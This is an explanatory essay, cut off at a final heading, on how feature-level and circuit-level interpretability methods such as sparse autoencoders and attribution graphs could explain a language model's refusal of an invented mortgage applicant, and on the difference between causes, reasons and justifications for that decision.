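# What feature-level and circuit-level accounts could tell a person about their own decision

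## What an applicant is asking, and what can be read inside a model

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of artificial intelligence research that studies the computations inside a neural network. Researchers can now describe part of what happens inside a language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, while it produces a single answer. A feature-level account lists the human-readable concepts that were active in the model at that moment. A circuit-level account describes how those concepts, or the model's components, act on one another to produce the answer. Researchers developed these methods mainly to understand and check models. A person whom a model has refused a loan, a job or a service also has an interest in these accounts, but how much they would tell that person depends on what the person wants to know.

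Dana, an invented applicant, asks a lender for a $270,000 mortgage on a $300,000 home, which is 90 per cent of its value. She earns $62,000 a year, has a credit score of 640 and has been in her job for seven months. The lender's software writes these facts into a short text and passes it to a language model. The model can output only A for approve or B for deny, and it outputs B.

In *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, Bank of England researchers Tripathy and Buckmann (2026) used a similar arrangement to study mortgage decisions. They prompted the model to act as an expert underwriter, gave it an applicant's name, credit score band, income, loan amount, loan-to-value ratio and county, and asked it to answer A or B. A language model computes a raw score, called a logit, for every piece of text that could come next, and a higher logit makes that piece more likely. They set every logit except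 those for A and B to minus infinity, which left only those two to compare.

For Dana the number to watch is the logit gap: the model's score for "deny" minus its score for "approve". (Tripathy and Buckmann subtract the other way round, so in their work a positive number favours the applicant.) Dana's gap is +1.2. A standard formula, the softmax, turns the two logits into probabilities, and with only two options it comes down to this:

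P(deny) = 1 / (1 + e^(−gap)) = 1 / (1 + e^(−1.2)) ≈ 1 / 1.30 ≈ 0.77

Only the gap between the logits matters. Logits of 14.2 and 13.0 give the same result as 2.2 and 1.0. If the lender takes the letter with the higher logit, as Tripathy and Buckmann did, any gap above zero means refusal. Dana then gets her loan only if something lowers the gap by more than 1.2.

The figure of 0.77 is the probability of a letter, not a 77 per cent chance that Dana will fail to repay, which is the kind of thing an ordinary credit model estimates.

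### Why a lender would use a language model at all

Most lenders would not use generative AI to score an applicant, or not yet. The ECB's *AI workshops with banks 2025* (2025) records what 13 banks told the European Central Bank, which supervises the euro area's largest banks, between May and August 2025. Ten of them used AI for credit scoring. None reported using generative AI for it, and they gave development time, cost and trustworthiness as obstacles. Singh, Schupbach and colleagues (2025) report in *AI's impact on banking* that the banks relied mainly on decision-tree models, which sort applicants through a series of splits on their data. The article warns against generalising from so small a sample, and practice may have changed since. Regression, which adds up weighted inputs, is also common. Esade's *AI, credit risk management and data protection* reports a European Banking Authority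 finding that most banks with permission to use internal models rely on regression to set their capital requirements for credit risk, though that is a different task from deciding on one applicant.

When a decision depends on only a few numerical inputs, a lender can explain a refusal fairly simply. In *Explainability and justification of automatic-decision making*, Tajouri, Meinard and colleagues (2026) give an example in which the risk score starts at 0.4. A low income adds 0.2, two recent defaults add 0.3, and a stable job subtracts 0.1, so the total is 0.8, which is over the limit. Sums like this can mislead when the model is complicated. In *Justifiability and AI*, Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026) object that the usual methods fit a simple approximation to a complex model after the fact, and that the approximation for one applicant need not hold for the next. Such an approximation does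 not show the model's internal workings. This objection is a good part of the case for looking inside the model, although the tools for doing so also involve approximations.

Language models attract interest because they can extract information from text that has no fixed format. Some researchers therefore propose combining them with conventional credit models, which typically predict better from ordinary tables of figures, as Tripathy and Buckmann acknowledge. Someone seven months into a job might attach a letter explaining that she had moved to a better-paid post in the same line of work. A scoring model that records employment only as months in the job can't use that explanation.

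### Three requests in one question

*Making AI Intelligible*, by the philosophers Cappelen and Dever (2021), describes Lucie, a fictional applicant who, like Dana, asks why. Her bank turns her down for a mortgage because an AI system has given her a credit score of 550. The bank shows her the network's structure, its training history and the calculations for her own case. None of this helps, so she asks more plainly whether the reason was her low income, the late card payments in her early twenties, or the fans of French film she follows on Twitter.

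Suppose the bank could tell Lucie that the French film fans affected her score. She would then know something about its cause, but she might still wonder whether the system had treated her taste in films as evidence about her finances or whether the connection was accidental. She would surely also ask whether a bank should refuse anyone on such grounds. When she asks "Why me?", she could want to know what caused the output, which considerations the decision rested on, or what makes the refusal acceptable. Lazar (2022), in *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation*, similarly distinguishes explaining an act by its causes from explaining it by the agent's motivating or justifying reasons. He adds that whether an explanation is adequate depends on what its audience needs it for, and that one that satisfies an expert may be incomprehensible to anyone else.

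Philosophers call any fact that helps explain why something happened an *explanatory reason*. For example, Dana might read that the model answered B because the entry "seven months" raised its score for B. Such a reason may have nothing to do with the applicant's merits. When Tripathy and Buckmann tried a version of their main model that had not yet been trained to follow instructions, it approved everyone, however poor their credit. They suspect this happened because A, the letter for approval, is more common than B in its training text. If so, the letter's frequency explains the approvals but doesn't count in any applicant's favour.

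A *motivating reason* is the consideration in light of which someone made a decision. Here, the lender might tell Dana, "We refused you because you have been only seven months in your job, and we took that as a sign that your income may not last." The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016) separates motivating from explanatory reasons with the case of Othello, who kills Desdemona because he wrongly believes that she has been unfaithful. His motivating reason is her supposed infidelity, but the fact that he believes in it explains the killing. Similarly, suppose a clerk typed "seven months" for an applicant who had spent seven years in her job, and a human underwriter refused her for it. The underwriter's motivating reason would be her supposedly short employment, and the explanation would be that the form showed seven months.

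Usage varies. Babic and colleagues treat motivating reasons as the causes of a decision and also call them "explanatory" reasons. That may do little harm when the decider is a person, but with a model it would settle by definition the disputed question of whether a cause inside the model is thereby a reason on which the model decided.

A *normative reason* is a consideration that counts in favour of a decision, whether or not anyone acted on it. In Dana's case, one might be that people who have recently changed jobs are more likely to lose their income, which counts against lending Dana this much. If the claim about job changers is false, there is no normative reason, which is also why Othello had none. If it is true, it may still be outweighed by other facts, such as a long record of paying rent on time. Whether a consideration counts also depends on the standard applied. An earlier version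 of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* traces normative reasons to many kinds of norms and values, including moral, legal and prudential ones. A fact can favour refusal on grounds of profit even if the law forbids the lender to use it.

A *justification* goes further and shows that the decision was acceptable by a standard the lender may properly apply to the person. The lender might tell Dana, "Our policy for loans above 85 per cent of a home's value requires a year in the same job. We apply it to everyone, and it is there to keep borrowers out of debts they cannot carry." Tajouri and colleagues illustrate the difference with two messages to a refused borrower. In the first, the lender tells her that her income is below the threshold for covering the instalments safely. In the second, it defends the threshold by citing its credit policy, statistical models and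 regulatory guidelines, and offers to review the decision once she has newer income figures. The researchers consider a justification successful if its recipient can find the reasons legitimate through reasoned deliberation, even if the outcome goes against her.

Acceptance alone is too weak a test, however, as an example from Tajouri and colleagues shows. An employer's software rejects everyone who lives outside a wealthy neighbourhood, and the employer says it likes to hire locally to support the community. Some rejected candidates might well be persuaded, but the stated reason may still be a pretext for excluding poorer or more ethnically diverse applicants. A justification therefore has to meet a standard that does not depend on whether people find it persuasive. A justification also differs from an excuse. The lender whose clerk mistyped the form can plead an honest mistake, which may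 reduce the blame, but the refusal was still wrong.

Babic and colleagues hold that what matters to people subject to automated decisions, including loan decisions, is a right to a justification rather than a right to an explanation. This is partly right, but it understates the importance of causes. An applicant refused a loan because of a typing error in her file will have a hard time challenging the refusal if nobody tells her that the error caused it.

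### From Dana's application to the letter B

Before a language model processes Dana's application, software splits the text into tokens, which can be words, parts of words, digits or punctuation marks. The model then processes the tokens through a stack of layers. Gemma-3-12B-IT, the Google model at the centre of Tripathy and Buckmann's study, has 48 layers. At each layer, the model holds a list of several thousand numbers, called activations, for each token position. Each layer uses the lists it receives to compute new values, which it adds to those lists.

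Layers also carry information forward from earlier positions to later ones, so by the last token before the answer, a single list can reflect Dana's income, her credit score and her seven months in the job. After the final layer, the model converts the list at that position into logits, and the gap between the logits for B and A decides her application. Tripathy and Buckmann read the activations at this position, layer by layer, because any information that affects the answer has to pass through it.

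They could do so because Google publishes Gemma's weights, the learned numbers that fix how each layer computes. Dana has no such access, and neither does a lender that rents a closed model from its developer. Even access to the activations would not fully explain her refusal. Lazar points out that an effect in systems of this kind may come from the training data, later rounds of training or the software built around the model. The activations show what the model computes between the finished prompt and the logits, but not why the lender chose that prompt or decided to let a letter settle the matter.

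The obvious place to look within a layer is the neuron, a small unit whose activation is a single number. Lucie's bank uses a network with ten layers of 128 neurons and about 150,000 connections. She points to one neuron in the middle and asks what its first output, 13,483, has to do with her creditworthiness. The bank replies that the number means nothing by itself and that only the network as a whole yields an assessment.

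In a language model, one neuron commonly responds to several unrelated things, perhaps calendar dates, a symbol in computer code and mentions of a new job, so a high reading does not show which of them was in the text. The usual explanation is that training packs more concepts into a layer than the layer has neurons. This works because a combination of neurons can represent a concept, and any one passage involves only a few of those concepts.

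In a toy case with two neurons, "short time in job" raises neuron 1 by 0.8 and neuron 2 by 0.6, while "large loan for the home's value" raises neuron 1 by 0.8 and lowers neuron 2 by 0.6. A reading of 0.8 on neuron 1 fits either concept, but a reading of 0.6 on neuron 2 as well points to "short time in job." A third concept could lower neuron 1 and leave neuron 2 unchanged, and the two neurons would then represent three concepts.

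A combination like this is a direction in the model's activations, so researchers train separate tools to find directions, which they call features. Many features match a concept that people can recognise. Using features instead of neurons, researchers could answer Dana in three ways. A list of active features shows which concepts were present in the model when it answered B, and how strongly. An attribution graph is a diagram, specific to her application, of how those features influenced one another and the logit gap. A task circuit is the set of components or features, with their connections, that carries out the mortgage task across many applicants, so it is closer to a rule.

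## Active features: what was present in the model when it refused

To list the active features, researchers start with the activations at the last token before Dana's answer. They turn these into concepts by training a sparse autoencoder, a second and much smaller network that rewrites the activations as a sum of a few features out of many thousands. Researchers don't choose the concepts in advance, so people have to work out afterwards what each feature responds to, and many of the mistakes happen at that stage.

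### How a sparse autoencoder finds features

Kerrigan, Barr and Bertini (2026), in *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, describe a small case. Their language model sorts news articles into world, sports, business, and science and technology. The layer they studied has 768 activations for each token. Their autoencoder has 6,144 features, of which at most eight can be active for any one token.

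The first half of an autoencoder, the encoder, computes how active each feature is:

z = ReLU(E·h + e)

Here h is the list of activations, and E holds one row of learned weights for each feature. For each row, the encoder multiplies the weights by the matching numbers in h, sums the products and adds a learned offset from e. ReLU then replaces negative results with zero. The output, z, is a long list of feature activations, nearly all of them zero.

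The second half, the decoder, tries to rebuild the original activations from z alone:

ĥ = D·z + c

Each column of D is the direction of one feature. The decoder multiplies each direction by its feature's activation, sums the results and adds another learned offset, c.

Training adjusts all these weights to make the following quantity as small as possible:

loss = ‖h − ĥ‖² + α(z₁ + z₂ + z₃ + …)

The first term, the reconstruction loss, adds up the squared differences between the original activations and the rebuilt ones. The second, the sparsity penalty, grows with the total activation of the features, so it pushes most of them to zero. Shu, Wu and colleagues (2025) explain in *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* that without this penalty, the autoencoder could reproduce its training data but fail to separate the concepts. If α is too high, the autoencoder loses information. Many newer autoencoders,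 including the one for news articles, drop the penalty and keep only the k strongest features. A researcher has to choose either α or k, so the length of Dana's list depends partly on that choice.

The toy case with two neurons shows what the penalty does. Its three concepts have the directions (0.8, 0.6), (0.8, −0.6) and (−1, 0). Suppose the neurons have values of 1.2 and 0.3. Activations of 1.0 for the first concept and 0.5 for the second reproduce those values exactly, as do activations of 1.5, 1.0 and 0.8 for all three. The penalty is 1.5α in the first case and 3.3α in the second, so training favours the shorter description. This preference is an assumption about how the model works, which the low loss does not prove.

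### How a feature gets its label

Training identifies each feature only by a number. To name a feature, researchers run the language model on a large collection of text, record the passages that activate the feature most, and look for what they have in common. If nearly all of them are about people who have just started a job, "short time in job" is a reasonable label.

Researchers usually have another language model describe the features, because there are thousands to name. Dugan, McDougall and colleagues (2026), in *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders*, did this for a detector of AI-written text. For each feature, they sorted documents into bands by how strongly the feature activated, with a separate band for documents where its activation stayed at zero. They took ten documents from across the bands, cut each to a snippet around the most active token and highlighted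 the tokens that mattered. Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite then described the feature in at most 20 words.

Researchers can also label a feature by comparing its direction with the model's output vocabulary and listing the words it makes more likely. Shu and colleagues cite findings that these labels are more useful for controlling what a model writes. The two methods can produce different labels, since one describes what activates a feature and the other describes its effect on the output. Dana would want to know both. It is a separate question which of them, if either, determines what the feature means.

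### Dana's refusal as a sum

Suppose an autoencoder near the model's output finds four features worth listing when the model processes Dana's application. The figures below are invented.

| Feature | Activation | Effect on the gap per unit | Contribution to the gap | Gap without it | Letter without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loan high relative to property value | 3.5 | +0.40 | +1.4 | −0.2 | A (approve) |
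| Short time in job | 2.0 | +0.35 | +0.7 | +0.5 | B (deny) |
| Formal letter | 1.5 | +0.20 | +0.3 | +0.9 | B (deny) |
| Steady income | 1.8 | −0.50 | −0.9 | +2.1 | B (deny) |
| Everything else | | | −0.3 | | |
| Total | | | +1.2 | | |

If nothing else changed, removing "loan high relative to property value" would lower the probability of B from 0.77 to 0.45 and reverse the refusal. Removing "short time in job" would lower it only to 0.62, so Dana would still be refused. Even removing both "short time in job" and "formal letter" would leave the gap at +0.2.

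"Formal letter" responds to the style of the text. Because the lender's software words every application in much the same way, the feature probably adds about 0.3 for everyone. It doesn't reflect anything about Dana, but it could lead to a refusal for an applicant whose gap would otherwise be just below zero.

The contributions add up because the last step, from activations to logits, is linear: the model multiplies each activation by a fixed weight and sums the results. Let u be the weights for B minus the weights for A, and let d₁, d₂ and so on be the directions of the features. Then

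gap = u·h = z₁(u·d₁) + z₂(u·d₂) + … + u·c + u·(h − ĥ)

Each of the first terms is an activation times a fixed effect per unit, as in the table. Models such as Gemma also rescale the activations just before this step, and switching off a feature changes the scale slightly. But the rescaling multiplies all remaining contributions by the same positive number, so it can't turn a refusal into an approval.

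The "everything else" row combines the last two terms of the formula with all the features too weak to list. The final term, u·(h − ĥ), comes from the part of the activations that the autoencoder failed to reconstruct. A small total in this row, such as −0.3, could be the sum of large pieces that nearly cancel, such as +2.0 and −2.3. A lender who shows Dana the table should therefore check the size of each piece before calling the row unimportant.

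An autoencoder at layer 20 of 48 gives no such sum, because 28 more layers still have to process what it finds, and they are not linear. If "short time in job" is active at layer 20, later layers may use it to activate another feature, perhaps "income may stop". Switching it off could then lower the gap by much more than 0.7. Alternatively, later layers may pick up the same fact from the tokens "seven months", in which case the gap might hardly move. To find out, researchers have to ablate the feature: they set it to zero, run the remaining layers again and read the new gap. (Tracing the route from one feature to the next is the purpose of attribution graphs.)

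Ahsan and Wallace (2025), in *Can SAEs Reveal and Mitigate Racial Biases of LLMs in Healthcare?*, used a measure very close to Dana's gap. They gave a model a patient's notes, asked a yes-or-no question and took the logit for "Yes" minus the logit for "No". A feature's effect was the amount this number would change if the feature were set to zero at a given token, summed over all the tokens. They approximated these effects, as is common when there are thousands of features to test. A lender testing a handful of features for one refused applicant could instead rerun the model with each feature set to zero at each token in turn.

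Switching off a feature is not the same as changing the facts. If Dana asked for $240,000 instead of $270,000, "steady income" might also respond differently, because the same salary would have to support a smaller loan. Dugan and colleagues tested how well the two kinds of change agree in their detector by asking a language model to rewrite documents to remove one feature and leave the others alone. They then compared the change in the detector's score with the importance their method had given that feature. On academic peer reviews, the correlation was between 0.69 and 0.81, where 1 would be perfect agreement, and the score moved in the expected direction for 89 to 99 per cent of features. On a wider mix of texts, the correlation was only 0.36 to 0.62. A contribution of +1.4 is a fair hint about what a smaller loan would do for Dana, but the lender should run the model on the changed application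 before telling her what to expect.

### Active, contributing and decisive

A feature is *active* if its activation is above zero. It *contributes* if it moves the logit gap, and it is *decisive* if the model would have output the other letter without it. All four of Dana's listed features are active and contribute, and one is decisive.

A feature can be strongly active and have a fitting label without causing the model's answer. *Circuits Updates* (2026), a set of preliminary notes from the interpretability team at the AI company Anthropic, gives a simple example. The researchers asked a model for the colour of grass. Two features were active on the same word of the question, and both seemed to be about green, because similar texts activated them and both made words for green more likely. Inhibiting one changed the answer from "Green" to "Red", but inhibiting the other did not change the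 answer.

The second feature turned out to concern green as a numerical colour code. When the researchers asked for the code for green instead, inhibiting this feature changed the answer from the code for green to the code for blue. So it was a working part of the model, and it was active when the model answered the question about grass, but it did not decide that answer. (It may still have shifted the scores a little, since a test that looks only at the final word can't detect small contributions.)

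To see how often labels of this sort mislead, Anthropic assembled ten groups of three to five similar-looking features. In each group, only one feature changed the model's behaviour on a given prompt when the researchers weakened it. They asked Claude Opus 4.7 to rank the features in each group and scored the position of the right one from 0 (first) to 1 (last), so random guessing would average 0.5. When Claude saw only the texts that activated each feature most, it averaged 0.457, barely better than chance. The average fell to 0.446 when it also saw the words each feature promoted, and to 0.355 when it also saw the later features each one connects to. Ten groups are a small sample, and the researchers picked them because the features were hard to tell apart. Even so, a lender with a plausible list of labels would be unwise to rely on it without ablating the features.

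Whether a feature is decisive also depends on the rest of the application. If "steady income" had contributed −1.5 instead of −0.9, Dana's gap would have been +0.6, and removing either the loan feature or the job feature would have reversed the refusal. If it had contributed only −0.4, the gap would have been +1.7 and no single feature would have been decisive, although the loan feature would have contributed as much as before. It would be absurd to tell Dana in that case that nothing caused her refusal. An account limited to decisive features is therefore least informative for applicants whose features weigh most heavily toward refusal.

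### Text classifiers explained through their features

Published work has mostly dealt with less fraught tasks than lending. *Unveiling Decision-Making in LLMs for Text Classification* (Le Bail, Dentan and colleagues, 2025) examines a set-up close to the lender's, in which a language model reads a text and puts it in a category, in most experiments by outputting a single token. The study covers seven models and four tasks: sorting news by topic, film reviews into positive and negative, tweets into offensive and inoffensive, and tweets by sentiment.

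Their tool, ClassifSAE, is a sparse autoencoder with two additions. An ordinary sparse autoencoder learns many features that are irrelevant to the category. The researchers therefore trained theirs together with a simple linear classifier, which receives only some of the features and must reproduce the language model's chosen label, whether or not that label is correct. This gathers the features relevant to the choice into one group. They also penalized features that are active in more than a tenth of the texts, to discourage vague ones. For decoder models like Dana's, the autoencoder works on the activations at the token just before the answer.

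They looked for 20 concepts per model and task. To test whether these were enough, they replaced the model's activations with a version rebuilt from the concepts alone. Averaged over the four tasks, 96 to 98 per cent of texts kept their label, depending on the model. That is a good result, and the same test suggests a first check for Dana's case. If the rebuilt activations give A, the list of features cannot explain why the model output B.

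They then removed one concept at a time. When a concept was active in a text, removing it changed the label in only 10 to 18 per cent of cases on average, depending on the model. Another method, HI-Concept, which trains its concepts to have a large effect, reached 34 per cent on one model, but the texts that shared one of its concepts had less in common. A concept that is easy to name may not be the most influential, and the researchers conclude that current methods do not fully reconcile ease of naming with influence.

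Le Bail and colleagues averaged only over texts in which a concept was active. Suppose a feature is active in 2 per cent of applications and reverses half of those decisions. It then changes only 1 per cent of all decisions, which a bank's auditors might overlook, but 50 per cent of the decisions in which it is active. The 50 per cent figure is still an average, so an applicant who asks about her own refusal needs the test run on her own file.

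Their account of a single text shows how informative such a list can be. The model classified a news-agency report that Lithuania's basketball team had beaten the United States 94–90 at the Olympics as world news instead of sport. Three of the tool's concepts were active. Two related to sport, and the third, which was strongly active, related to world events. The researchers then estimated how much each word contributed to that concept's activation, which pointed to "(AFP) AFP", the agency's tag, which often appears in reports on world events. They describe such estimates as noisy, and switching off the third concept for this article would be a more direct test. Still, the explanation is specific enough for a person to use, as an applicant who learned that a letterhead had counted against her would have strong grounds for complaint.

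In most of their experiments in *Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability*, Gallifant, Chen and colleagues (2025) classified texts using a language model's features instead of the model's own answer. They took autoencoders that Google had trained for its Gemma 2 models, added up each feature's activations over all the tokens of a text, and recorded 1 if the total exceeded 1 and 0 otherwise. They then trained a logistic regression on these values. This classifier adds up a weight for each feature recorded as 1. The tasks included spotting toxic messages and harmful requests, and sorting bank customers' questions into 77 types.

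The classifiers scored above 0.8 on F1, a measure that penalizes both missed cases and false alarms and has a maximum of 1. Features from the middle layers tended to do best, and on average features did better than word counts or the model's raw activations. The advantage over raw activations was sometimes small. On toxic messages in several languages, classifiers using the middle layer of one 9-billion-parameter model scored 0.794 with features and 0.792 with raw activations.

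For one text, a classifier of this kind produces a list of features and weights that add up exactly, but the list explains the new classifier, not the language model. If a lender trained one on Dana's features and it also refused her, the weights would not show why the language model had answered B. In another experiment, Gallifant and colleagues used features to predict whether a 9-billion-parameter model would answer factual questions correctly. Features from a separate 2-billion-parameter model predicted this nearly as well as the larger model's own, and sometimes better, even though nothing inside the smaller model could have caused the larger one's answers. Kerrigan and colleagues give a similar warning about their own tool, which ranks features by how often they accompany a given prediction.

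A lender could avoid this mismatch by letting the feature-based classifier make the decision. Dugan and colleagues propose this approach for detecting AI-written text. They discarded every feature whose label scored below 0.7 on a test of accuracy and trained a logistic regression on the rest. The detector can then list the features that contributed most to its decision on any document. One version reached an F1 of 0.91 on familiar kinds of text, against 0.98 for an ordinary neural detector. On unfamiliar kinds, it did much better than the neural detector, scoring 0.92 against 0.75. Making decisions readable may therefore reduce performance less than lenders fear, at least for this task.

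The features the model relied on are often trivial, though. In peer reviews, one of the strongest signs of AI authorship was the word "thorough". Another was a double colon after a bold heading, which occurred in 11 human reviews and more than 54,000 by GPT-4o. A reviewer accused of using AI would understand this explanation but might be furious about it. The researchers find it unclear which of these signs a detector should be allowed to use. *Self-Regularization with Sparse Autoencoders for Controllable LLM-based Classification* (Wu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "unintended" for features that developers don't want a classifier to use, such as the hospital or the appointment date when the task is to diagnose a disease. The paper warns that deleting such a feature removes only its direct influence, because other features may carry the same information.

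### When the label is wrong

Everything in Dana's table depends on the labels in its first column. Ahsan and Wallace found that such labels can be unreliable when they applied ready-made features of a Gemma 2 model to hospital discharge summaries. One feature, with the published label "references to vehicle maintenance and repairs", was often active on heart valve replacements. The label fairly described the general texts that activated the feature most, which were about replacing parts, but it was far too narrow. Another feature, supposedly about highway improvements, responded to the word "bypass" in notes about blood vessels.

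The researchers had a language model write new labels from the clinical notes. The first feature's new label was "medical procedures, interventions, or replacements, often involving valves or other devices". A lender would need to do the same with loan applications. If the label "short time in job" came from business news, the feature might respond to any short period, including seven months at an address. Dana would then get a plausible but false explanation. An error is easier to notice when the label clearly doesn't fit, as when Gallifant and colleagues tried text-trained features on photographs of clouds and one with a label about cloud computing was active for 89 out of 100.

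Labels also tend to describe a feature's strongest activations. Kerrigan and colleagues show a feature whose highest activations all concern the Space Shuttle. At lower levels it responds to space probes, but also to *Star Trek* and to a sentence in which someone "shuttled" from one place to another. Another feature responds to nuclear weapons at its strongest and to international conflict in general at lower levels. Dana's activation of 2.0 for "short time in job" therefore means little until someone compares it with the feature's usual range. If the label was based on passages that scored 8 or more, it may not apply to her at all.

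Sometimes the problem is that the autoencoder has split one concept across several features. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes how a feature for punctuation can split into separate ones for commas, full stops and question marks, with none left for punctuation in general. In Dana's case, the contribution of +1.4 might split into "small deposit" at +0.6, "loan above 85 per cent" at +0.5 and "large mortgage" at +0.3. Removing just one of these would not reverse the refusal, so a lender testing one feature at a time would wrongly conclude that the size of the loan had not been decisive. The remedy is to group related features and remove them together, but somebody has to judge which are related.

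General features can also have what *Tree SAE* (2026) calls "blind spots", cases they miss because more specialised features have taken them over. The sparsity penalty encourages this because the penalty is lower when only the specific feature is active than when both are. A feature for high loans might stay at zero for Dana because another feature covers loans of exactly 90 per cent. Its absence from her list would not show that the size of her loan did not affect the model's decision. This problem is known as absorption, and *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) reports average rates of up to about 0.35, with higher rates in larger and sparser autoencoders. Making the autoencoder smaller would not solve the problem, because one with too few features tends to merge concepts that often occur together. If people new to a job usually have little in savings, a single feature might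 stand for both but be labelled only as being about the job.

Researchers test labels, usually by giving a language model only the label and some new texts and asking it to predict where the feature will be active. Dugan and colleagues did this with 50 documents per feature and scored each label by the correlation between the predicted and actual strength. They also ran an informal check on some features by turning each label into an exact search pattern. About half of these labels matched their features almost perfectly. The others were too broad to varying degrees, meaning the feature was active in only some of the places its label described.

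A high score can hide this fault. In their example, a feature responds to "Tom" only after "Hello". If every "Tom" in the test documents follows "Hello", the label "the word Tom" gets a perfect score. The label "short time in job" could also get a perfect score if the feature really responds to probation periods and every new employee in the test files is on probation. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses a harder test, which includes texts where the feature is inactive but a similar one is active. For Dana's lender, suitable test cases would include applicants who have just started a permanent job without probation, and applicants who have lived at their address for seven months but worked for the same employer for years.

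## Attribution graphs: how the facts of an application led to one answer

Dana's list of features gives "short time in job" a contribution of +0.7, but even with perfect labels it doesn't show which words activated that feature, or whether the model drew a further conclusion from it, such as that her income may stop. An attribution graph shows these links for a single input. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes a method for making such graphs and applies it to a small research model with 18 layers and to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024. Several other groups have since reproduced the method.

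### A readable stand-in for the model

Each layer of a language model has two main parts. Attention copies information from earlier positions in the text to later ones, which is how "seven months" can affect the activations at the last token. The multilayer perceptron, or MLP, then uses neurons to process the activations at each position separately. A sparse autoencoder describes the activations at one point in the model but not the computation that produced them. A transcoder imitates the MLP's computation by learning to produce the same output from the same input, with sparse features in place of the neurons.

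Ameisen and colleagues used a *cross-layer* transcoder. Each of its features reads from one layer and can write to the MLP output of that layer and of every later one. For the third layer, the imitation works like this:

a₃ = JumpReLU(E₃·x₃)

ŷ₃ = D₁₃·a₁ + D₂₃·a₂ + D₃₃·a₃

Here x₃ is the list of activations that enters the layer, and E₃ and the Ds are learned weights, as in an autoencoder. JumpReLU sets a result to zero unless it passes a threshold. The imitated output, ŷ₃, is the sum of what the features of layers 1, 2 and 3 contribute to layer 3's output. Training again balances accuracy against sparsity.

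Models often repeat or strengthen the same signal over many layers, and the cross-layer design makes graphs shorter by merging these repeats. When the researchers gave their small model the analogy "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", an ordinary transcoder for each layer produced a chain of seven features, all about Copenhagen. The cross-layer version merged them into features in the first layer. But merging can also hide real steps. In the layer-by-layer graph, features for Copenhagen and Denmark went on to reinforce each other, which the shorter graph did not show.

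Researchers build a *replacement model* by swapping every MLP for its imitation. On a varied set of texts, the best replacement for the small research model predicted the same next token as the original only half the time. (The test left out tokens that were very easy for the original to predict and those it got wrong.) So researchers correct the replacement for each input they want to explain. They copy the original's attention patterns and rescaling factors and hold them fixed, and at every layer and position they add back whatever the transcoder failed to reproduce, as error nodes.

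The corrections guarantee that the corrected version gives exactly the same output as the original on that input, so the matching output is no evidence that the two work in the same way.

### Dana's graph

Holding attention fixed makes the links between features simple. Everything between one feature and the next is then multiplication and addition, and the researchers define the strength of a link, or edge, as

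edge = activation of the source × effective weight

The effective weight is the sum of all the direct routes from the source's output to the target's input. Some routes stay at one position, while others pass through attention heads, the units that copy information between positions. If a head at the last token gives the word "months" an attention weight of 0.3, it passes on 0.3 times what it reads there. If the edges into a feature add up to more than its threshold, their total is the feature's activation.

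The graph below is a much simplified example for Dana. The numbers are invented, and each feature has the same total effect on the gap as in the earlier table.

| Node | What feeds into it | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Loan high relative to property value | "90 per cent" +3.1, error node +0.4 | 3.5 |
| Short time in job | "seven months" +1.7, error node +0.3 | 2.0 |
| Steady income | "$62,000 a year" +1.5, error node +0.3 | 1.8 |
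| Formal letter | wording of the text +1.5 | 1.5 |
| Income may stop | short time in job +1.2, steady income −0.6, error node +0.4 | 1.0 |
| Logit gap | loan high relative to property value +1.4, income may stop +0.5, formal letter +0.3, short time in job +0.1, steady income −0.6, error node −0.5 | +1.2 |

The edge from "short time in job" to "income may stop" is an activation of 2.0 times a weight of 0.6, or +1.2. Each unit of "income may stop" adds 0.5 to the gap, so this path adds 0.6. "Short time in job" also adds 0.1 directly, which brings the total to the +0.7 on Dana's list. Most of that total therefore comes through the conclusion that her income may stop.

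This is more useful to her than the list was. She didn't mention any risk to her income in her application, so the model would have inferred it, and she can respond to that inference, for instance with a letter explaining why she changed jobs.

The sums hold only while the same features stay active. If researchers switched off "short time in job", the inputs to "income may stop" would total −0.2. A feature can't fall below zero, so the gap would drop to 0.6 instead of the 0.5 that simple subtraction gives. Dana would be refused either way, but in a closer case the difference could decide the outcome.

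### Pruning, grouping and testing

Real graphs are far larger than this one. About a hundred features are active at each token, and even a short text can produce millions of edges. Ameisen and colleagues therefore rank the nodes by their influence on the answer and discard the weakest. They ignore plus and minus signs, scale the edges into each node so that they sum to 1, multiply along every path to the output and add up the paths. For "short time in job", this gives

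0.1/3.4 + (0.5/3.4) × (1.2/2.2) ≈ 0.03 + 0.08 = 0.11

By default, pruning keeps the nodes that account for roughly 80 per cent of the influence. This typically leaves about a tenth of the nodes and one edge in 500.

In Dana's graph, "formal letter" is the least influential feature, at 0.09, so pruning would remove it first, even though it can change the result in a close case. A lender that wants to explain close decisions should prune less, or separately list any weak features that could have reversed the result.

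Researchers then group features that play the same role. When the small model completed "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG", three features were active on the word "Digital", each responding to it in different forms and contexts. Only the initial D mattered here, so the researchers treated the three as one. They grouped features by hand, but Arora, Wu and colleagues automated this step in *ADAG* (2026). Grouping is a matter of judgement, so two analysts could give Dana different diagrams.

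Because the graph describes the replacement model, its links are only hypotheses about the original. To test them, researchers suppress a group of features in the original model and check whether later features and the answer change as the graph predicts. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to complete a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas. The graph ran from features for Dallas to features for Texas and on to "Austin", with some links directly from Dallas to "Austin". When the researchers suppressed the Texas features and activated California features found with a similar question about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento".

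A similar test for Dana would suppress "short time in job" and activate the features the model uses for people with ten years at one employer. If the gap barely moved, the lender should not give her seven months in the job as a reason for refusal.

Such tests are weaker than they look. The researchers hold attention fixed here too, which nearly guarantees that a direct link between two features will pass. The effects on later features and on the answer are more informative. The researchers also often had to push features well below zero to change the output, and they usually chose the range of layers where the intervention worked best. A successful test shows that a feature can change the answer, but it is a poor guide to how much the feature contributed at its normal strength.

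### A diagnosis that the question never mentioned

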